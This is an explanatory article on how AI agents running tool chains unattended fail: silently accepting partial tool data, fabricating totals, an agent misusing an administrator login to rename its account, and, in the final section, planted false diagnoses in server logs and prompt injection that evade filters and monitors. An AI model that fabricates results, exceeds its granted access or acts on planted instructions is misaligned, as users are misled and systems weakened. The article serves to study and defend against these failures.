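# How language models fail when they run chains of software tools without human oversight

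## How a language model directs a chain of tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, so developers connect it to other software, such as databases, web services, file systems and a computer's command line (the shell). The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. By repeating this cycle, the model can work through a long job, choosing each step based on the result of the last. People usually call this combination of model and tools an AI agent. Programming is the main use so far, making up nearly half of the sample in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of about a million tool requests from agents running on the company's Claude models.

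Often nobody checks an agent's steps before it takes them, and the agent can then fail in ways that a chatbot cannot. It can act on a wrong figure from a database, delete a file that nobody has copied, or make a mistake in the second step and base thirty later steps on it.

An agent has two parts. The *controller* is the language model, which chooses a step, reads the result and chooses the next. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. The controller writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. The harness runs the call and returns the result, so the controller never accesses a database directly.

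### The control loop

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is a good example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its harness in detail. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the inputs it accepts, some facts about the computer such as the current folder, and the user's goal. Given this prompt, the controller produces either a message for the user or a tool call. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell tool and supplies a command that prints the file README.md. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the controller. This loop may repeat for hundreds of calls, and it ends when the controller produces a message and no further call.

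The controller therefore works only from the prompt. Each round's prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a wrong number that entered in round two is still there in round forty and looks no different from the right ones. The *context window* limits how much text the model can take in at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The loop stops when the controller writes that it has added the diagram or sent the file, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether this is true.

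### Five steps through a sales report

Suppose a shop manager asks the controller to send the regional director last month's sales report and tidy up afterwards. The controller calls the database tool to get the month's records, then a calculator to total them. It writes the report, which leaves working files in a temporary folder. It emails the report to the director, deletes the temporary files, and sends the manager a message that the job is done.

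These five calls have very different effects on the world. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, defines four yes-or-no labels that a tool's supplier can attach to it: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something or merely add, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed system. The table below applies these labels to the calls for the sales report and adds a column on undoing each call.

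| Step | Only reads | Destroys something | Safe to repeat | Reaches outside | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales records | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nothing to undo |
| Total them | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nothing to undo |
| Write the report | No | Only if it overwrites an older file | Yes | No | Yes, by deleting the file |
| Email it | No | No | No, the director gets two | Yes | No |
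| Delete the temporary files | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only from a backup |

The label for destructive tools does not cover the email, because sending it destroys nothing. But sending it is an *irreversible action*, meaning that neither restoring the model's own state nor calling another tool will undo the effect. Anthropic, using Claude to classify the calls, estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, which is about 8,000 calls in a sample of that size. Its example was an email to a customer.

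When a tool has no labels, the standard defaults to the riskiest value for all four. The labels are only hints, and a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The maintainers therefore tell developers to enforce any guarantee through stronger means, such as network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code).

### Writing a run down

The full record of one run is its *trajectory*. A standard way to write one comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a model alternate between reasoning in words and acting. At step t the controller writes a thought hₜ and makes a tool call, or action, aₜ; the harness returns an observation oₜ. With g for the goal and m for the final message, a run of n steps is

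τ = (g, h₁, a₁, o₁, h₂, a₂, o₂, …, hₙ, aₙ, oₙ, m).

The context at step t is everything up to that point,

cₜ = (g, h₁, a₁, o₁, …, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

and the controller amounts to a rule π(hₜ, aₜ | cₜ), which gives a probability to each possible next thought and call. The notation here is a slight adaptation. Yao and colleagues treat a thought as a special sort of action, one that changes nothing outside the model and so brings back no observation. In the sales run n is 5, and o₁ is the batch of records from the database.

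That sequence leaves out the state of the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds it as a state x at each step, which the agent sees only in part. A mail server's "accepted" response, for example, is an observation and doesn't establish that the report is in the director's inbox. The paper also defines the task by four things: an outcome G, conditions I that must stay true throughout, a set A of authorized actions, and a budget B. The agent completes the task if G holds in the final state, but it completes the task within policy only if every action also belonged to A and the conditions in I held wherever they applied. So a run can deliver the sales report and still break the rules, for instance by copying in the whole customer list.

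### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for what goes wrong in computers well before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

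Suppose the job that copies sales into the database crashes on the 24th of the month. The crash is the fault. The controller then totals just over three weeks of sales, and the low total in its context is the error. If the controller notices that the records stop early and retrieves the rest, it corrects the error before any failure occurs. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. The failure occurs when the email goes out with the low total, but the manager reads only that the report went out on time. This is a *silent failure* because the run failed, raised no alarm and looked like success.

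A system can also fail while following its specification exactly, if the specification describes the job badly. For example, if a manager types "sales" but means sales less returns, the system will give a total that doesn't subtract returns.

Wang and colleagues apply the three terms to agents, with a running example from a simulated software company. The controller had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. It used its administrator's login to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The fault was the decision to rename an account when searching the staff directory would have been enough. The error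 was the assumption, from then on, that Alex had received the question. Only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and resetting the agent's memory would not have undone either.

### What a person does in the same job

A clerk in the accounts office who prepares the sales report follows the same five steps, but also does several things that no one wrote into the instructions. If a total is only three-quarters of the usual figure, the clerk notices and goes back to the records. The clerk deletes the working files last, after checking that the report opens. If the covering note mentions twelve shops and the table lists eleven, the clerk sees that they can't both be right. A clerk who is unsure stops and phones somebody, which takes ten minutes.

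People who supervise agents also interrupt to correct them. Anthropic had Claude sort half a million interruptions of Claude Code, its programming agent, by reason. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next (17%) was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

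A person who has already approved two hundred actions that day may catch none of these errors. Evidence of an error is often available, but someone has to use it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed.

### Degrees of supervision

Engineers have long graded how much of a task a person does, from everything to nothing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for agents, each named after the user's role.

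At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who runs the job and calls on the model for help with parts of it. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any moment, for example when the agent is stuck in an endless search or has cited references that do not exist. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads, asks for the user's preferences and shows the user its references. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is blocked, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can read a log and use an emergency off-switch. In the sales example, an approver would probably see the email before the agent sent it, while an observer would find out afterwards.

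Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action still has little autonomy. Claude Code works this way by default, with the user approving every action, but many users change the setting. Anthropic found that new users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works.

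Across other developers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic could not see reviews that took place after a call, so the true shares may be higher. More human involvement in complex tasks would be safer, but it seems hard to achieve because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An *unattended run* is one in which no person reviews the steps before they take effect. Every run at the observer level is unattended, and an approver's agent also runs unattended between requests for approval.

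### From the first controllers to the unattended runs of 2026

ReAct gave an early indication of how models fail when they use tools. It compared a sample of wrong answers from a model that could search Wikipedia with a sample from a model that could only reason. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of those with it. With search, 47% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and tool call, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

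In *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) described a general scheme with five parts: a large pretrained model that acts as the "controller", a set of tools, an environment, a perceiver that passes feedback to the controller, and a human. They tried 18 tools and concluded that models such as ChatGPT could use them effectively with simple prompting. They also urged caution in using such systems where the stakes were high.

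ToolEmu, one of the first tests of what these agents might break, also dates from 2023. Because trying unproven agents on real bank accounts would be risky, ToolEmu used GPT-4 to simulate the tools. When the agent issued a call, GPT-4 made up a plausible result. The test covered 311 tools in 144 cases. Li and colleagues report that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged were confirmed as real-world risks. That failure rate is for 2023 models and doesn't show how often current ones fail. By early 2026 there were 40 safety benchmarks for agents, up from two in 2023, but when Li and colleagues tested twelve models on four of them, the rankings showed no detectable agreement (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

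The runs also got longer. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a web browser that a swarm of agents had built for Cursor, a maker of programming software. Projects of this kind run for days or weeks, and the systems were still buggy and incomplete. A month later, in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave Codex an empty repository, full access and the single job of building a design tool. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes scientists moving from managing each step to giving a team of agents several days of work. By November, Anthropic had published *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act.

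These cases are extreme. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds early in the year, and only one in a thousand went past 45 minutes. They still matter because failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), which brings together 27 papers. Better harnesses do not necessarily prevent these failures. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) covers software that keeps a run going through crashes, and one of its headings is "Durable is not the same as correct". A run that survives a crash also keeps any errors it has already made, such as a wrong total.

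Some people let a model run unattended and check its work only at the end. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that wakes five times a day and starts a Claude Code session on eight code repositories. Claude Code sorts reported problems, repairs failing automated checks and writes features that Holloran requested the night before. Holloran then reviews and merges the proposed changes, and the next session starts from the result.

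## Believing wrong or incomplete data from tools

When nobody reviews a run, only the controller sees what the tools return. If a database refuses a query, the harness adds an error message to the context, and the controller can try again, use another source or tell the user that the data is unavailable. But a query can also return half its rows, or last week's prices, in the usual format and with no error message. A refusal is safer because it shows that something went wrong. With incomplete or outdated data, the controller can still finish the job, and the run ends in a silent failure.

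All of this can happen without an attacker, although people can also falsify data on purpose. Error messages can be wrong too, as when a tool reports a failure after the action has gone through.

### A total from half the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that had to find a total revenue. The correct answer was $48,750, and the agent reported 32,000. The error arose in five steps:

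1. The controller called a tool to read the revenue data.
2. The tool returned half of the rows. The call succeeded, and nothing marked the result as incomplete.
3. The controller treated the rows as the complete data.
4. It added them up, correctly, to 32,000.
5. It reported this as the total revenue "across all rows".

Step 3 is *silent ingestion*, which means accepting faulty tool data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging it. Nothing after that step looks wrong. The total matches the rows in the context, and it isn't suspiciously low because the half of the data that came back held about two-thirds of the revenue.

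The final message m agrees with the observation o₁, but o₁ does not match x, the state of the world. A check can catch this error only if it has other information about x, such as a row count that the database reports separately. Stale data causes the same problem. Yesterday's stock count has the right format and a believable value, so only a date or a second source would show that it is old.

### Nine faults and four agents

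To measure how often this happens, Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic. Its eight tools work on real files with real access permissions, real databases, a small local web server and a restricted shell. Each of the 30 tasks needs at least two to seven tool calls and has a known answer, which can also be reached by an alternative route.

Each faulted run has one of nine faults, injected at a chosen call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, so a retry has a 50% chance of success. The other six faults persist no matter how many times the controller repeats the call.

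Four agents each completed 525 faulted runs, 2,100 in all. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the four, compared every final answer with the known one. A run counted as correct if the answers matched, even if the agent had used a workaround. It counted as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a *fabrication* if the agent stated as fact a result that the tools did not support. The 32,000 counts as a fabrication, although the controller did not invent the number.

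| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18.9% | 33.0% | 67.6% | 62.9% | 45.6% |
| Fabricated | 25.9% | 18.7% | 5.5% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Honest failure | 55.2% | 48.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. This difference matters in an unattended run because a person can follow up on a failure the model reports but has no reason to look into a fabrication.

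The kind of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, with no error | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Succeeds half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Succeeds half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
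| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Succeeds half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents that were denied permission almost never reached a correct answer, but they usually failed honestly. Agents with partial data reached the right answer much more often, but also fabricated far more often (38.3% against 15.3%). The 38.3% is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the query had returned a single row. If every fabrication came from the remaining runs, the rate among them was about 56%.

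The success rate for denied permissions was low partly because the harness stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers removed this block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%. These results don't show whether an unattended agent should unlock files, since somebody may have locked them for a reason.

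The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model explained 3.8%. Most of the variation came from something else, perhaps the particular task or chance.

### Evidence for silent ingestion

In runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or never. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gap partly reflects differences in fabrication rates between types of fault. A truncated result never fails visibly, so every run with partial data falls into the group with few retries.

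Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a tool call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps. If the fault was persistent, another call would have returned the same bad data.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned: misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so that model often fabricated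 even when it had no data to misread.

### Written reasoning and a request for honesty

The agents normally wrote out some reasoning before each call. When the researchers removed this step, the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. The reasoning mainly led the controller to admit failure where it would otherwise have fabricated an answer, because it gave the controller a chance to note that a result looked incomplete.

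An instruction to report missing data and never make up a value had a smaller effect, lowering fabrication to 13.7%. It worked best when the tool returned an explicit error. When permission was denied, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. The instruction did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after). A controller that mistakes half the rows for the complete data can follow the instruction and still report the wrong total.

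### A monitor with four checks

Kaynar and colleagues then added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agent. After an error appears in a run, the monitor reviews each later step and can send the agent instructions to change its approach, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also examines the final answer.

In an early version, the monitor simply judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The researchers replaced this judgment with four checks, three of them in ordinary code:

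1. *Grounding.* The code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. *Surface.* If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputation.* For a sum, average or count, the code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. It does this before the grounding check can object, because a correct total may not appear in any single tool output.
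4. *Drift.* The monitoring model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was given.

After an objection, the run continues and the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken objection need not destroy good work. With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Most of the overhead came from the step-by-step reviews, which added 6.4 model calls to an average run of 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only agent that gave fewer correct answers with the monitor. Its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, while its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points.

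However, fabrication on partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor can miss errors like the one in the revenue example. The figure of 32,000 matches the rows that the agent retrieved, so it passes the grounding and recomputation checks. It also answers the right question, so it passes the drift check. The step-by-step review doesn't help either, because it begins only after an error appears. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. With the drift check switched off, it did not reduce fabrication on partial data (40.7%).

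These checks can catch an answer that doesn't match the tool outputs, but they can't show that the outputs are complete. Testing for completeness requires checking the data as it arrives, for example by comparing the number of rows with a separate count or confirming that a month of sales contains every day.

### Visible and silent faults in other tests

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a similar gap among stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and compares explicit faults, such as a "not found" error, with implicit ones, where the response is correctly structured but has the wrong content. For each fault, they measured how often agents that met it recovered suitably, by retrying, switching to another tool or giving up on an impossible task.

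Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, agents recovered from about 81% of temporary explicit faults but only 28% of temporary implicit ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for explicit and 18% for implicit. The gap between explicit and implicit faults averaged 37 percentage points. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% with temporary explicit faults and just under 6% with temporary implicit ones.

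The warning helped some models a lot. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks under temporary implicit faults, up from 7%. This seems to conflict with the RetryRealistic result, where the honesty instruction failed, but the difference may be due to the type of bad data. Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example of an implicit fault, which a controller can recognize as impossible if it checks, while a list with half its rows missing may contain nothing impossible.

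Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, distinguished three silent faults: partial data, stale values and factual errors. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a recovery guide listing alternative tools, retry rules and past success rates. The guide raised the share of tasks completed by 18 to 25 percentage points under timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses. Recovery advice is of little use to a model that hasn't noticed a fault, and the results for silent faults were worse. The share of tasks completed rose by 8.5 points with partial data and 2.7 with stale values, and fell by 4.6 with factual errors.

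*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing tests of customer service, everyday errands and web search, and ran 24 models, including GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The faults affected either the user's instructions or the tools' results, and accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Outright tool failures did the most damage and incomplete results had a milder effect, which seems at first sight to contradict the idea that partial data is especially dangerous.

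But this ranking compares average scores, which don't separate fabrications from honest failures. Partial data also looks milder than a denied permission in RetryRealistic if we compare only success rates (39.5% correct against 6.6%). Partial data leaves more tasks solvable, but it also makes the remaining failures harder to see. A developer who tracks only the success rate would conclude that partial data is a minor problem.

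Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that, for most models, faults in the middle of a run did more harm than those near the start or end. They suggest that a model acts cautiously early in a run and has few choices left near the end, but that in the middle it acts more decisively on the data it has gathered and so mistakes bad data for good data. They did not test this explanation directly. They had also tuned the faults to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference model, so ordinary faults may be less damaging.

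### What happens when the agent knows the fault

If agents fail mainly because they don't notice a fault, then telling them about it should help. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested this with ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. Every task stays solvable. The researchers ran each one both with working tools and along an intended recovery route, to confirm that the correct answer was still within reach. They used five kinds of hazard:

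| Hazard | What goes wrong | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description, for example because a field has a new name | 42% |
| Invocation error | The controller picks the right tool, but its inputs go missing or change on the way | 26% |
| Execution failure | The call arrives, but the tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected form, such as with added units | 58% |
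| Cross-source conflict | Several sources are incomplete or disagree | 32% |

The twelve models solved between 21% (Kimi K2.6) and 51% (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 43%, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash 42% each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41%. The others were GPT-4o, MiniMax-M2.7 and three versions of Qwen.

These scores partly reflect strict rules. Agents had ten rounds per task, with one action per round, and the standard prompt allowed only one retry of a failed tool. Even an agent that correctly diagnosed the fault could therefore run out of attempts.

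Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after a failure, on a sample of 200 tasks. Ten extra rounds with no further information raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering 60 to 80% of the loss caused by the hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, reached 77.5% with the hint and 53.5% with the extra rounds.

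So the models could often fix a problem once they knew what it was. The comparison may exaggerate this a little, because the limit on retries applied only when there was no hint. The hint also came from researchers who had created the fault and already knew that the agent had failed. An unattended controller lacks this information unless its tools provide it, for example by marking a result as incomplete or giving the date of the last update.

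After a visible failure, agents usually called the same tool again. They did so in 44 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, but models that retried more often were not clearly more successful. Retrying may fix a timeout, but it won't fix an error caused by a renamed field.

### Results with no data behind them

An agent can also report a tool result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave 13 older models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and measured how often this happened. The share of runs with a fabricated result and no successful call ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

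The harness caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model made no real tool call, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the call, so the user read what the model had expected the tool to return. A harness that cuts off the model's text after each call and waits for the result would prevent this. Qwen2.5-14B made real calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% of runs when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

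Crude scoring can hide the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a script searched its answers for words from the reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked which tool calls had run and whether the reported values came from them.

Gurram also tested a monitor that used only fixed rules. One rule withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool output, much like the grounding check in RetryRealistic. It often withheld good answers, partly because it counted list numbers and parts of dates as results. Another rule withheld the answer after a second tool error. Under the stricter scoring, the monitor as a whole identified wrong answers no better than chance. The grounding check in RetryRealistic flags an answer only when none of the main values has a source, and the agent can then try again, so it is less likely to block a good answer over a stray number.

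*ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find the right note or record but don't read its contents, and instead write their next step for the format they assume it has. In 900 runs of Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 from 2025, one recurring failure was an over-helpful substitution for an item that did not exist. For example, a request for the sales of a shop that isn't in the database could produce the sales of a shop with a similar name. The tool returns accurate data for the wrong shop, so checking the numbers against the tool output would not reveal the error.

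### Training with faulty tools

Developers usually train agents with tools that work. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, partly with tools that failed or returned truncated, wrong or irrelevant information. They also made some simulated users vague or inconsistent. Their method, NoisyAgent, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds.

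Training starts with clean runs and adds faults gradually. The schedule depends on the gap between the success rates in clean and faulty runs of the same tasks:

Δ = P(success | clean) − P(success | faulty).

When Δ falls below 0.05, the system makes the faults harder and adds them to more runs, up to half of the total. It also scores clean and faulty runs separately, because otherwise a good attempt with broken tools might look poor beside an average attempt with working ones.

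On the retail tasks in AgentNoiseBench, Qwen3-8B succeeded 24.1% of the time before training, 36.4% after training with NoisyAgent and 31.8% after the same kind of training without faults. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 31.1%, 43.2% and 37.7%. Both models also improved slightly on the ordinary version of the test. Mixing clean and faulty runs mattered most. When every training run contained faults, Qwen3-8B succeeded only 13.3% of the time on delivery tasks with faults, compared with 16.0% after training without faults and 21.5% with the full method. Without the gradual schedule, it succeeded 20.0% of the time.

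Some of the researchers had also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the faults in training closely resemble those in the test, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar faults. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues provide some independent support. Their training added 10.5 percentage points on factual errors, where their written guide to recovery had made the model worse, and about 5 points on partial and stale data. However, they trained only one small model, once. Neither study measured fabrication, and both rewarded the agent mainly for completing the task, so they don't show whether the agent became more honest when it still failed.

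### Do stronger models or more reasoning help?

Stronger models generally do better, but they improve less at handling faults than at the tasks themselves. Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in size, success when the tools worked rose by about 18 percentage points and recovery from faults rose by about 5, though six models from several families give only a rough trend. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues report somewhat more encouraging results. On one set of retail tasks, faults lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate by 40 points and Qwen3-235B's by 16.

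Other comparisons show no clear benefit from size. In ToolBench-X, a "Lite" model came first, ahead of GPT-5.4. In the 900 runs from 2025, Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) was only slightly better than Granite 4 Small (32 billion) on some uncertain tasks. DeepSeek V3.1 was more reliable than both, mainly because of reinforcement learning after its initial training.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is more mixed. In RetryRealistic, removing reasoning increased fabrication for all four agents. In ToolBench-X, Qwen 3.5 35B solved 42% of tasks with its reasoning mode on and 37% with it off. But Wang, Chen and colleagues found that in most settings, reasoning models kept a smaller share of their normal score when faults appeared than non-reasoning models did. The reasoning models often mistook the bad data for an important clue and built a careful argument on it.

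Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, because a reasoning model often starts with a higher score and can lose a larger share of it yet still finish ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception to the pattern in the customer-service tests, where faulty tools lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning and from 0.71 to 0.48 without it. RetryRealistic gives the cleaner comparison for fabrication, because it ran the same models on the same faults and removed only the written reasoning.

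Reasoning can only help if something in the context reveals the fault, such as a negative stock count or a month of sales that stops on the 24th. A truncated list of plausible rows may not reveal it. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least of the four agents overall, but still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than the agents in these experiments, which include GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, and may well have lower fabrication rates. But a stronger model still can't see rows that the tool never returned, and has to look for signs that they are missing.

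## Planted data, bad instructions and mistaken beliefs about the environment

In the cases so far, tools failed by accident and the controller passed on what they returned. A controller can also go wrong because somebody has falsified the data it monitors or given it a bad procedure, or because it mistakes a live system for a test. Falsified data leads to silent ingestion, just as a truncated table does. The other two problems can mislead a controller even when every tool returns accurate data.

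### A false diagnosis in the server logs

Companies use agents to keep websites and other online services running. When an alarm goes off, perhaps because a site is returning too many errors, the agent reads the system's *telemetry* (its logs, performance figures and records of requests). It works out a cause, then suggests or carries out a repair.

Some telemetry contains text from strangers. For example, when a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the server may log the address exactly as the visitor typed it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of ways to control agents, describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

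*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested what an outsider could do with this channel. The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge and could only use the service as any visitor would. The attacker's requests caused errors, and the logs recorded those errors along with text the attacker had chosen. The text gave a plausible but false cause and a matching repair, such as returning a program to an older version with a known security flaw. If an agent believed the diagnosis and made the repair, it would weaken the system.

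The researchers ran the attack 180 times against agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that maintained a simulated social network, shop and hotel booking site. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of runs. GPT-4.1 did so less often than GPT-4o (84% of runs, compared with 96%), and both are much less capable than the models of December 2026, so the rate may now be lower. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make it more convincing to a person reviewing the repair.

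### False facts and hidden instructions

A better-known attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or file, telling the model to drop its task and do something else. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injections in place of the false diagnosis, and none worked. The agent recognized the text as malicious in about 54% of these runs and ignored it in about 43%. When it ignored the text, it typically still proposed a repair for the errors the attacker had caused.

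Companies sell filters that scan a model's input for injections. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every false diagnosis, and a third filter, DataSentinel, missed 85%. None of the three flagged harmless text. A false diagnosis is harder to detect than an injected instruction because it offers the cause and repair the user wants, while an injected instruction conflicts with the user's goal. To catch a false diagnosis, a filter would need information about what was actually wrong with the server.

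The planted text in these tests was still partly an instruction, because it recommended a repair. An attacker can also plant false facts without recommending any action. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent chooses software libraries by how often each has worked in the past. The attacker sends in false reports that a secure library has failed and a malicious one has succeeded. These reports look like any others, so a filter can't detect them by their wording. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) calls the attack on server logs an "input integrity attack", a term that fits the library example even better.

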